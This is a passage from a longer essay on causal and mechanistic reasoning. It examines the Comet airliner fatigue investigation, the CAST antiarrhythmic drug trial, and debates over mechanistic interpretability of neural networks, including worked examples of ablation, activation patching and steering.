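The airline stopped its Comet flights, and a committee of engineers considered what might have caused the crash. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) lists the possible causes they identified, including vibrating control surfaces, severe gusts, faulty controls, fatigue in the wings, a weak window panel and an engine fire. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause but had no proof, so de Havilland modified the aircraft to guard against all of them. The head of the Air Registration Board, which certified British airliners, wrote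 that the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a second Comet, Yoke Yoke, crashed near Naples after leaving Rome, killing all 21 people on board.

The committee had not suspected fatigue in the cabin's main structure. In 1953 de Havilland had pressurised the front section of a cabin 18,000 times before it cracked at the corner of a window, and the company expected an airliner to make only about 10,000 flights. Gusts also bend the wings many times in a flight, whereas the cabin is normally pressurised only once.

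The second accident made cabin failure a more likely cause. Both aircraft had been nearing the top of their climb. The modifications, though not intended as an experiment, seemed to rule out many of the other causes because they had failed to prevent a second crash.

### How a crack grows

Metal can break under a load it has already carried thousands of times. Engineers call this *fatigue*. Each repetition of the load lengthens a small crack slightly, until the remaining metal is too weak to hold and tears suddenly. The crack usually starts where the stress, or force per unit area, is highest.

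In a thin cylinder under pressure, the stress around the circumference is

stress = pressure × radius / thickness

The Comet's cabin had a radius of 1.6 metres and a pressure difference of about 57 kilopascals, which gives a calculated stress of about 128 megapascals in the thinnest skin. The alloy breaks at about 450 megapascals. The measured stress over most of the skin was about 69 megapascals, probably because the frames and stiffeners carried some of the load. But at a window, the force that the missing metal would have carried has to go around the opening. This force concentrates at the corners, and a rivet or bolt hole near a corner raises the stress further.

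Withey (2019), in *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*, applied a rule for crack growth that Paris and Erdogan published in 1963:

da/dN = A(ΔK)ᵐ, where ΔK = Δσ√(πa)

Here a is the length of the crack, N is the number of flights, Δσ is how much the stress rises and falls in each flight, and A and m are constants for the material. From tests on old Comets, Withey estimated that m was about 5. Doubling Δσ therefore makes a crack grow 2⁵, or 32, times as fast, and so does quadrupling the crack's length. If the stress is the same all along its path, a crack spends about seven eighths of its life reaching four times its original length, so an inspector may have little time to find it once it is large enough to see.

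### The tank at Farnborough

After the Naples accident, the government asked Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, to investigate. Hall decided to test a whole cabin and chose Yoke Uncle, a Comet that had already made 1,231 pressurised flights. The engineers built a tank around it and filled both the tank and the cabin with water. They pumped extra water into the cabin to reach flight pressure, released the pressure, and repeated the cycle, while hydraulic rams bent the wings to imitate gusts. Five minutes of testing represented a two-hour flight.

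The investigators pressurized the cabin with water because water hardly compresses and so stores little energy. If they had used air, the bursting cabin would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb, probably destroying the evidence of where the crack began. They also surrounded the cabin with water to support the weight of the water inside, which would otherwise have loaded the structure.

The cabin burst in June after about 3,057 pressurisations, including those from real flights. Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2016), in *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity*, place the origin at the lower rear corner of the forward escape hatch, and Withey traces the crack to a rivet hole there. Algae in the water had discoloured part of the broken edge, so the crack must have been open for several cycles before the final tear. The cabin failed during a periodic test at a pressure one third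 above normal, but the court of inquiry thought a few more ordinary cycles would have had much the same effect. The tank test did not reproduce engine vibration or the loads of take-off and landing. Percy Walker, who headed the Establishment's structures department, estimated that 3,060 flights in the test might equal about 2,500 in service.

Hall's team had to reconcile this result with the 18,000 cycles that de Havilland's specimen had survived. They attached strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, near the corners of Yoke Uncle's windows. From the readings, they estimated that normal cabin pressure stressed the metal at the window's edge to about 66 per cent of the alloy's breaking strength. De Havilland had calculated 43 per cent, but that figure was an average over two or three inches of skin.

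De Havilland doubted the new figure because its test specimen had once held at twice the normal pressure. On this estimate, that pressure would have raised the stress to about 30 per cent above breaking strength. The metal at the corners had stretched permanently instead of breaking, and afterwards normal pressure produced much less stress there, so cracks grew more slowly. De Havilland then used the same specimen for its fatigue test, although it no longer represented an ordinary Comet cabin. The court's expert advisers thought the stretching explained at least part of the discrepancy. The specimen also had a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, which might have changed the stress around them.

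### Three aircraft with different lifetimes

Yoke Peter had made 1,290 pressurised flights and Yoke Yoke only 900. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, agreed that Yoke Peter's cabin had burst but was not fully convinced that fatigue was the cause. If a Comet typically lasted about 3,000 flights, it seemed improbable to him that two would fail after about 1,000.

Walker replied that aircraft built to the same drawings differ in the thickness of their metal and the fit of their rivets. Experience suggested that at high stress the longest life could be at least nine times the shortest, and the lives of these three aircraft differed by a factor of only 3.4. Nobody could tell from a single test whether Yoke Uncle was typical. The first aircraft in a fleet to fail are likely to be among its weakest, so early failures are less surprising than Tye's argument suggests.

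Tye accepted that the tank test had shown fatigue to be a *possible* cause, and that it would become the most probable one if investigators could eliminate every other. This is a fair account of what reproducing a failure can show. The test could have counted heavily against fatigue, for example if Yoke Uncle had survived 30,000 cycles. But it could show only that fatigue can burst a Comet's cabin, and a bomb can do so too. The investigators needed the wreckage to show that fatigue had burst the lost aircraft's cabin.

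### Evidence from the sea bed

The Royal Navy searched for Yoke Peter with underwater television cameras, and by the end of August 1954 salvage crews had recovered about 70 per cent of the aircraft by weight. Investigators reassembled the pieces on frames. Paint and scratches from the cabin wall formed a pattern across the wings that continued over the places where they later broke. The cabin must therefore have burst while the wings were still whole. The burnt metal indicated that the fire had lasted about three minutes, roughly the time the burnt part of the wing would have taken to fall from 30,000 feet, so the break-up had caused the fire.

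The engines also looked suspicious at first. One had lost its turbine disc, and the hubs that held the other three discs were about to break. De Havilland's engineers suspected that the wing had suddenly pitched nose-down with the engines still running. To test this, they hung a running engine from a pivot and let it swing like a pendulum. When it turned at nearly 180 degrees a second, its hub broke in the same way. Hall's team also built wooden models of the Comet, designed to come apart where they thought the real aircraft had, and released them from a balloon. The pieces fell in a pattern similar to that of the wreckage on the sea bed.

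The inquiry rejected one remaining rival explanation, that the adhesive between the skin and its stiffeners had failed. Bruno Jablonsky, an engineer who worked with wooden propellers, based this explanation on failed glue joints he had seen in the wreckage. But the rear of the cabin had hit the sea open end first, and the impact had torn apart joints of every kind. Yoke Uncle's adhesive was still sound after 3,521 hours of flying and the tank test.

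After Yoke Uncle burst, the investigators reasoned that a bursting cabin would have thrown some pieces clear, so they extended the search back along the flight path towards Rome. In August they received a section of Yoke Peter's roof that an Italian fishing boat had found. It contained two small windows covering radio aerials. The first break in the cabin had run through the corners of these windows, and experts found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole near one corner.

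The tank test and the wreckage therefore showed the same kind of failure, a fatigue crack near the corner of an opening, although the openings were different. The court thought the bolt hole was the probable starting point but could not be certain, because the break also passed through a small manufacturing crack at the opposite corner, where nobody found signs of fatigue. The same establishment did both investigations, and by then it was looking for fatigue, so the results were less independent than Perrin's measurements on grains and Millikan's on droplets. Even so, a fault in the tank test could not explain the cabin paint on Yoke Peter's wings.

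Yoke Yoke lay too deep to recover. The court said only that its accident might have had the same cause.

### What engineers could now change

The modifications after the first accident had addressed a long list of guesses about its cause. Now de Havilland could reduce the stress that made the cracks grow. It promised to use thicker skin and redesign the windows and other openings. With Withey's value of m, making the skin a fifth thicker would multiply the life of a crack by about 2.5, provided the stress fell in proportion.

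The metallurgist Alfred Murphy told the inquiry that it was unnecessary to pursue "the last final speck" that had set off the crack. An aircraft can tolerate the small flaws that manufacturing inevitably produces if the general stress is low enough. On Franklin-Hall's question of how finely to describe a mechanism, a description at the level of general stress is enough for practical purposes here, because engineers can lower the stress throughout a cabin but cannot find every flaw.

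Withey notes that the weight added by the fix made the original Comet uneconomic as a passenger aircraft. Comets did not return to airline service until 1958, with a later model.

De Havilland published its findings and discussed them with organisations in Britain and abroad, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, so other manufacturers and regulators could use them too. The Air Registration Board decided to require tank tests of complete cabins. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* quotes a 1956 British rule that the cabin must be one "which has not been used previously for strength test work", a condition that would have ruled out de Havilland's 1953 test.

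Designers also stopped relying on calculations of how long a structure would last without cracking. Wanhill and colleagues describe the *fail-safe* approach that followed, in which an aircraft must be able to survive with a crack large enough for inspectors to find easily. At first this approach did not require full-scale tests, but regulators now demand them for new designs and variants of old ones.

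### Were the square windows to blame?

Neither of the known Comet failures began at an ordinary passenger window. As Aerossurance points out, one started at an aerial opening and the other at an escape hatch. The popular story blames the crashes on square windows, and the FAA also puts much of the blame on "squarish" windows. The location of the two failures does not entirely rule out the windows as a weak point, because de Havilland's 1953 specimen cracked at a window corner.

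A better objection is that the shape of the openings was only one of several causes. Wanhill and colleagues, drawing on a 1987 analysis by Swift, point out that the bolt hole in Yoke Peter was cut at an angle to take the bolt's head, which left a thin, sharp edge in the skin. The frames around the cabin had gaps where the stiffeners passed through, and no straps bridged the gaps to stop a crack. If the crack had grown midway between these gaps, the cabin could have survived until the damage was large and easy to see.

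Manufacturing flaws probably mattered as well. In *Fatigue Failure of the De-Havilland Comet-I*, Withey (1997) estimated that Yoke Peter's crack began from a defect about a tenth of a millimetre long. In the 2019 lecture, Withey examined a replica of the broken surface and identified a probable starting defect that extended about 1.5 millimetres from the bolt hole. The bolt's head would probably have hidden it. Withey calculated that the crack would cause failure after 1,272 flights, 18 fewer than Yoke Peter made. The close agreement must be partly luck, because when m is 5, a 4 per cent error in the stress changes the predicted life by about a fifth. Still, the calculation shows that a small flaw could plausibly have grown to failure in the time available.

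All of this is consistent with the court's conclusion. The court blamed high stress around "the windows and other cut-outs", not their squareness in particular. But it means that rounding the windows would not have been enough. The Comet 2 had rounded windows, and University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* reports that cracks started at the rivet holes when engineers repeatedly pressurised its cabin.

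## Medicine: drugs that corrected the heartbeat and raised the death rate

In the 1980s many cardiologists prescribed drugs that removed irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack. Like De Havilland, which had tested the Comet's cabin, they had reasons to trust the drugs. A large trial finally compared deaths among patients taking one of two such drugs with deaths among patients taking a placebo, a dummy pill. Patients taking the drugs died more than twice as often.

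### The case for treating extra beats

In a heart attack, part of the heart muscle loses its blood supply and dies. Survivors often have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, instead of at its natural pacemaker. Most patients do not notice these beats, but doctors suspected that they could set off a fast or chaotic rhythm in the ventricles, which can stop the heart from pumping and kill within minutes.

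In *Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?*, Bigger, Weld and Rolnitzky (1982) analysed 24-hour heart recordings from 430 heart attack survivors. About a quarter had ten or more extra beats an hour, and these patients were 2.6 times as likely to die within a year as the others. Frequent extra beats often went with a weak heart, itself dangerous, but they still predicted death after the researchers allowed for other risk factors. Drugs could control about 90 per cent of these *arrhythmias*, or irregular rhythms. This suggested that the drugs would save lives, but researchers had tested only some of the steps in that argument.

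| Step | Evidence before the trial |
|---|---|
| Patients with frequent extra beats die more often | Observed in several studies |
| The extra beats help to cause those deaths | Assumed |
| The drugs suppress the extra beats | Tested in patients |
| The drugs do no other harm that outweighs the benefit | Assumed |
| Patients who take the drugs live longer | Earlier trials were too small to tell |

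The extra beats might have been partly a sign of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Post-Infarction Program* (2010) describes a study in which weak pumping raised the risk of death by a factor of 2.4, and frequent extra beats raised it by a factor of only 1.6. Researchers can adjust only for damage they have measured. Doctors also knew that the drugs sometimes made the rhythm worse, but not how often this killed patients.

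Doctors treated patients even though Bigger and colleagues had pointed out that there was no definitive trial. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, reports that by 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide, two of the most popular drugs, and that advertisements in medical journals had played down the risk that the drugs could worsen heart rhythms.

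### The trial

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency, began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in 1987. According to NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the trial enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour but no severe symptoms from them. Their hearts also had to pump less strongly than normal, as measured by the *ejection fraction*, the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber expels with each beat. The limit was 55 per cent for patients within 90 days of their heart attack and 40 per cent for later patients.

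Every patient first took one of the drugs openly while doctors adjusted the treatment. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80 per cent, and whose short runs of rapid beats fell by at least 90 per cent, could continue. Of the 2,309 patients who had started by the end of March 1989, 1,727 met this standard (*Preliminary report*, 1989). The investigators then randomly assigned these patients either to keep taking a drug that had reduced their extra beats or to take a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

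Random assignment made the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody had measured, just as a random number generator made the barometer's needle independent of the air pressure. The preliminary stage also made the test favourable to the drugs, because everyone in the comparison was a patient whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed.

In April 1989 the board that monitored safety found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo, and the investigators stopped giving both drugs. The final count, which Journal Watch (1991) reports, was 63 deaths among 755 patients against 26 among 743, after an average of ten months:

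63/755 = 8.3%

26/743 = 3.5%

difference = 4.8 percentage points

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.5 to 7.2 percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Trials that stop early because of a striking difference tend to overstate it, but even an increase of 2.5 points would mean serious harm.

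Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, divided the deaths by cause:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |

Most of the excess deaths were of the kind the drugs were supposed to prevent. Non-fatal problems, including dangerous rhythms that patients survived, were about equally common in both groups, so tracking them would not have revealed the harm. Individual doctors could hardly have noticed it either. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect one or two deaths in ten months with the drugs, compared with one or none without them.

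NHLBI continued the trial with a third drug, moricizine, and had to stop that part early too because of excess deaths.

### Why suppressing the beats did not save lives

All three drugs block sodium channels, as *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages for Safety Pharmacology?* notes. In heart muscle, as in Hodgkin and Huxley's axons, sodium flowing into the cells drives the electrical impulse. Blocking some of the channels makes it harder for a stray impulse to start a beat, but it also slows impulses. In a scarred heart, a slow impulse can circle a damaged patch and return after the muscle has recovered, setting off another beat and then another. Maloney also warned that a drug could make a lethal rhythm easier to trigger when part of the heart was short of oxygen.

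This account is plausible, but the trial did not establish it. Echt and colleagues wrote that the mechanisms behind the excess deaths were still unknown. Slow impulses also do not obviously explain the 17 deaths from other heart problems, most of which followed another heart attack or heart failure.

The error in the original argument is easier to see in symbols. Let D be the dose of the drug, B the number of extra beats and R the risk of death. In the simplest case,

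B = B₀ − cD

R = R₀ + aB + bD

where B₀ and R₀ are starting values. The constant c is how strongly the drug suppresses extra beats, a is how much each extra beat adds to the risk, and b is the drug's effect on the risk by every other route. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that each unit of the drug changes the risk by b − ac. Researchers had measured c, and they had inferred from correlations that a was positive. Nobody had measured b, and it turned out to be larger than ac.

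Controlling a part therefore does not guarantee control over the outcome. An intervention can change the part as intended and still do harm in another way, or the part may matter less than it seemed to.

The trial did not show which of these was the bigger mistake, because the drugs were "fat-handed" interventions on the extra beats. The value of a might be zero or quite large. About 2.2 per cent of the placebo group died of an abnormal rhythm, against 5.7 per cent of those on the drugs. The drugs therefore caused such deaths in between about 3.5 per cent of patients, if they prevented none of the rhythm deaths that would have happened without them, and 5.7 per cent, if they prevented them all. Beta-blockers, another group of heart drugs, improve survival after a heart attack, and Maloney notes that this benefit is apparently unrelated to any suppression of extra beats.

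*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989), a letter in the New England Journal of Medicine, pointed out that the balance of benefit and harm also depends on the patients' level of risk. If a drug prevents half of all deaths from abnormal heart rhythms but causes a lethal rhythm in 3 patients out of 100, it will help patients whose risk of such a death is above 6 per cent and harm those whose risk is lower. This is one reason regulators still allowed encainide and flecainide for immediately life-threatening arrhythmias, although the trial had not tested the drugs in patients with those conditions.

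### Whether doctors need to know how a treatment works

Supporters of *evidence-based medicine*, a movement that ranks kinds of evidence by how far doctors should trust them, generally put clinical trials near the top and arguments from mechanisms at or near the bottom. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) gives two reasons for caution about such arguments. The body is so complicated that researchers rarely know all the mechanisms a drug affects. Even known mechanisms can respond unpredictably, and the paper cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat.

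The heart drugs also support Howick's further point about mechanisms with opposing effects. Doctors already knew that these drugs could either steady the heart's rhythm or disturb it, but they did not know whether the drugs would prevent more deaths than they caused. It is hard to see how they could have found out without counting deaths.

Howick also repeats an estimate that drugs of this type killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. That seems too high for these two drugs. If all 200,000 Americans taking them had faced the same added risk as the trial's patients, about 12,000 more would have died each year, compared with the more than 40,000 Americans who died in action in Vietnam. The estimate could be right only if it includes many other drugs or countries.

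Howick's best evidence that trials can be enough is that doctors have used effective treatments without knowing how they worked. People took aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain, and researchers still do not fully understand general anaesthesia. Patients can also die while doctors wait for a mechanism. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis showed that hand-washing reduced deaths from childbed fever, but many doctors rejected the finding, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain it.

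Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that medicine needs evidence of both correlation and mechanism. Williamson (2019) restates the thesis in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*: to establish a causal claim, researchers must normally show that the cause and effect are correlated, after allowing for other factors, and that some mechanism accounts for the correlation. Illari (2016) explains that finding a mechanism that links two correlated things makes it less likely that the correlation is due to a common cause. The correlation, in turn, shows that unknown mechanisms have not cancelled the effect of the one that was found.

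On this view, the heart drugs do not count against mechanisms, because doctors had not met the standard. They had part of a mechanism but no evidence that people who took the drugs lived longer. Williamson says that such failures confirm the thesis, under which a mechanism alone was never enough.

Williamson answers the aspirin example by saying that the thesis requires evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. Several large, careful trials can provide that evidence by ruling out chance, bias and other explanations of a correlation. Howick objects that this is circular because it infers the mechanism from the effect that the mechanism was supposed to help establish. The objection has some force, because if good trials can supply both kinds of evidence, the thesis requires little more than good trials in a case like aspirin. Williamson replies that trials are rarely good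 enough to supply both on their own.

The thesis makes more difference when the trials are missing or weak. Some newborn babies have lungs too immature to supply their blood with oxygen, and a machine can oxygenate the blood outside the body. Early studies without random assignment suggested that the machine raised survival from about 20 to 80 per cent, and doctors understood well how it worked. Researchers still ran at least five randomised trials, and babies in the comparison groups died. Williamson thinks the evidence was sufficient before those trials. Howick accepts a similar argument for using radiotherapy to shrink a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that presses on the windpipe. There were no obvious gaps in the mechanism linking a smaller goitre to easier breathing, and earlier studies had indicated that serious side effects were unlikely.

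They disagree more about a trial of prayer. In 2000 a researcher randomly divided 3,393 former hospital patients into two groups, and someone prayed for one group years after the patients had recovered or died. That group had had shorter hospital stays. Williamson would reject the result because well-established science leaves no room for such an effect. Howick thinks the trial's statistical weaknesses are reason enough to reject it, since the researcher may have measured several outcomes until one looked favourable. Those weaknesses are real, but most people would also demand far more evidence that prayer changes the past than that a new painkiller works. They would do so because of what they already believe about how the world works, so mechanisms matter at least in deciding how much evidence to ask for.

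*Inferring causation in epidemiology* (Broadbent 2011) uses the term *black box stance* for the view that researchers may infer causes without knowing how the cause produces the effect, as opposed to the view that they need a mechanism. Some AI researchers similarly prefer methods judged by their results. For encainide and flecainide, the black-box comparison of death rates was the one that gave the right answer.

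### Applying the result to other patients

A trial's result applies most directly to patients like those who took part. After the heart-drug trial, guidelines warned against flecainide and related drugs for people with many other kinds of heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that these warnings went beyond the evidence, because the trial included only heart attack survivors. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the excess deaths to scars and a continuing shortage of blood to the heart. It notes that only 19 per cent of the trial's patients had had an artery reopened, and another 19 per cent had undergone bypass surgery.

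If that explanation is right, the drug may be much safer in an unscarred heart with a good blood supply. Knowing the mechanism would help by showing which differences between patients matter. But Howick, Aronson and colleagues (2013) describe a difficulty called the *extrapolator's circle*. To know that a mechanism works the same way in a new group of patients, researchers may already need to know much of what they wanted to predict about that group. Like the reasoning of the 1980s, the case for giving flecainide to more patients rests on a plausible mechanism without a large trial of survival in the patients concerned, so it would be wise to run that trial first.

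## Why researchers look for mechanisms in neural networks, and why some doubt it

Researchers who argue for looking inside neural networks draw heavily on the history of science. Most earlier research on interpreting networks aimed to give simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) instead proposed studying individual neurons and the weights between them, for thousands of hours if necessary.

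### The microscope and the cell

Olah and colleagues observe that some sciences began when an instrument revealed a finer level of detail. Microscopes showed that living things consist of cells, and X-ray crystallography helped to reveal the structure of DNA. Each time, people gained new objects to study, so cell biology became a new kind of inquiry rather than a more careful zoology. Pictures of what individual neurons respond to might likewise give researchers new objects to study in neural networks.

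Olah and colleagues write that microscopes had little success for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a collection of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. Hooke made his discovery by looking and describing, without statistics, and they suggest that interpretability may be at the same stage.

This is a reason to try, but it says little about whether the attempt will work. People remember the instruments that opened up a science and forget those that led nowhere, and a network need not contain anything like a cell. Olah and colleagues were open about the risk. They recall that Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept the first two, which say roughly that cells are the units of living things and that each also exists as a distinct entity. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was wrong. In the same spirit,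 they made three claims about networks:

- **Features** are a network's basic units. A feature might be the presence of a curve or a floppy ear in an image. Each one corresponds to a *direction*, which is a weighted combination of the activations in a layer, such as 0.6 times one neuron plus 0.8 times another. Often a single neuron is enough.
- **Circuits** consist of features and the weights that connect them, and people can work out what they compute.
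- **Universality** means that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks learn different tasks.

Their best evidence for the first two claims comes from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. One of its early layers contains a family of neurons that seem to detect curves, each at a different angle. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for this reading, four of which concern what makes the neurons respond. If a computer adjusts an image to excite one of these neurons as much as possible, the image turns into curves, and the photographs that excite the neuron most contain curves too. It responds to artificial drawings of curves but not strongly to straight lines. If someone gradually rotates a photograph, the neuron stops responding as the next one in the family starts.

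The other three arguments concern the weights. Earlier neurons feed into the detector in a pattern that would pick out a curve, and later neurons use its output to detect things like circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set the weights by hand according to their understanding, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. This is probably the most convincing argument, for the same reason that the clock built from repressors was good evidence about repressors. The two groups of arguments can fail in different ways. A collection of photographs might not include something else that excites the neuron, but the incoming weights should show it. Olah and colleagues found no second cause, although they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

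They called their evidence for universality, the third claim, "anecdotal". Four image networks contained both curve detectors and a kind of neuron nobody had predicted, which detects coarse patterns on one side and fine patterns on the other. Universality matters mainly because it affects how much work the research takes. If it is false, interpretability researchers might have to start again with each new model, as biologists would with each species if every species had entirely different organelles.

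Claims about circuits are also easy to test, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. But such claims cover very little of a network, since the circuits Olah and colleagues studied often had fewer than a dozen features. They hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a whole network's behaviour down into statements about circuits. Nobody had shown that this was possible, and much of the later doubt is about whether it is.

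### A definition in four parts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the kind of explanation it seeks. The explanation must be:

- *model-level*, so that it concerns the network itself and not the product around it, which may also use search tools or combine several networks;
- *ontic*, so that it refers to things that really exist in the network;
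- *causal-mechanistic*, so that it follows a chain of causes step by step, instead of citing a correlation, a purpose or a general law;
- *falsifiable*, which their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), explains as yielding testable predictions.

Mach's view of atoms as convenient fictions would fail the second condition, however good its predictions.

An explanation can also predict a network's output correctly but misdescribe how the network computes it. Suppose two programs compute the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One adds them one at a time, passing through 3, 6 and 10, while the other multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both give 5,050, so a description of one program correctly predicts the other's answer but not its intermediate steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps match the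 network's activations, layer by layer.

Other philosophers had already connected this research with the literature on mechanisms. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook urged AI researchers to adopt the coordinated strategies life scientists use to make discoveries. Marcin Rabiza described the research as taking a network apart, finding out what each part does, and combining the findings into one account.

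Researchers differ on how much an explanation has to cover. *Mechanistic?* (2024) distinguishes a narrow definition, which requires causal mechanisms in the network's intermediate activations, from an even narrower one, which requires a complete pathway from input to output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's third condition is close to the second, since it requires a chain without unexplained gaps. A strict reading would exclude the account of the curve detectors, so the condition works better as a goal than as a requirement.

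### Three experiments from the laboratory

Researchers test these explanations with operations that roughly correspond to older laboratory ones:

| In the laboratory | Earlier example | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a part | Breaking gene i in a bacterium | *Ablation*: setting an activation to zero or to an average |
| Transplanting a part | Moving a working gene z into another cell | *Activation patching*: copying an activation from one run into another |
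| Stimulating a part | Sending a current into an axon | *Steering*: adding a chosen direction to the activations |

A made-up network with two neurons shows how they work. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are the brightness of two dots. The neurons' activations are a and b, and the output is y:

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, 4x₁ − 2x₂)

y = 6a + 0.5b

Here max(0, …) replaces a negative total with zero. Two different inputs give these results:

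| Run | x₁ | x₂ | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 17 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The output is 16 higher in the first run, mostly because of a. A researcher can test this by copying a from the first run into the second, which gives 6 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 13, an increase of 12. Copying b instead gives 6 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, an increase of only 4. Someone who only watched the activations might credit b, because it differs by 8 between the runs while a differs by only 2.

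Patching meets Woodward's conditions for an intervention unusually well. Overwriting the activation a cuts it off from the inputs, just as the nail cut the barometer's needle off from the air pressure, and leaves the rest of the network as it was.

Ablation measures something slightly different from patching. Setting b to zero in the first run lowers the output by 5, but the effect of b measured by patching was only 4, because b also adds 1 to the output in the second run and patching measures only the difference between the runs. Ablating a lowers the first run's output by 12 but has no effect on the second, where a is already zero. Ablating a neuron on one input can therefore fail to show that it is crucial on another.

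To steer the network, the researcher can subtract the second run's activations from the first run's, which gives the direction (2, 8). Suppose both dots have a brightness of 2, so a is 0, b is 4 and the output is 2. Adding the whole direction raises the output to 18, and adding half raises it to 10. Researchers find directions in language models in much the same way, by comparing the activations that different prompts produce.

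Patching can put a network in a state that no input would produce. Copying a into the second run made both activations equal to 2. Without patching, that would require x₁ to be −1 and x₂ to be −3, but a dot's brightness can't be negative. This causes no problem here because the output is a simple sum, but in a deeper network the later layers might respond to such a state in ways they never would in normal use.

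Another problem is *self-repair*, in which later parts of the network compensate for the change. Let the output now be 6a + c, where c is a neuron in a later layer and c = max(0, 12 − 6a). When a is 2, c is 0 and the output is 12. If a researcher ablates a, c rises to 12 and the output stays the same, so a looks useless even though it had been producing the whole output. If the researcher also holds c at zero, the output falls to zero, which reveals the role of a. Like deleting both copies of a duplicated gene, this method works only if the experimenter knows where the backup is.

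These experiments also help researchers decide whether an activation *represents* a property of the input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. First, the activation must carry information about the property, so that researchers can predict the property from it. A correlation between the two satisfies this criterion but not the others. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task. Third, it must be possible for the activation to misrepresent the input. Patching it in from a run where the property was present should make the network more likely to treat an input without the property as if it had it.

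### What is easier than in biology, and what is harder

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a strange science because researchers use experiments to study mathematical objects that they can already describe completely. Researchers can read and change any value exactly, and they can repeat a run perfectly. They also avoid one difficulty with gene deletions, because a trained network does not develop around a missing part the way a growing mouse does. A researcher can remove a neuron, run the network, put the neuron back and run the network again.

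But none of this identifies the parts. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but many seem to be *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Although overwriting the first neuron is a precise intervention on that neuron, it is a fat-handed intervention on any one of its meanings, because it also affects the other four. For years the leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. But researchers now dispute the main example of superposition in *Zoom In*, a car detector.

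Even if researchers found the right features, the weights could still mislead them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the hope of reading a network like a computer program. The weights seem suitable for this because they give the direct effect of one unit on another in every context. But a language model's features have to share a limited space when they pass information between layers, so two features that are never active together can appear to have a strong connection. Turner and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, call these misleading connections *interference weights*. In one of the company's models, many connections between features went unused while the model processed millions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

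Researchers have no design to consult either, whereas the Comet's engineers had drawings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe networks as grown rather than built. Networks are also enormous. At one minute per weight, one person working without a break would need about 61,000 years to look at every weight in a model with 32 billion. AI agents can now carry out some of these investigations, so size is less of an obstacle than it was in 2020. But people still have to understand the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *principle of explanatory optimism* is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that cope well with new data. They think the field cannot succeed if this conjecture is false.

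### Doubts about the approach

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott rejected that kind of optimism in 2025. They regard neural networks as complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour depends on so many interacting parts that researchers probably can't give a short account of what each part does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept a milder version of this worry, that low-level explanations may be difficult or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones. Someone who wants the equivalent of biology may then get only the equivalent of quantum mechanics.

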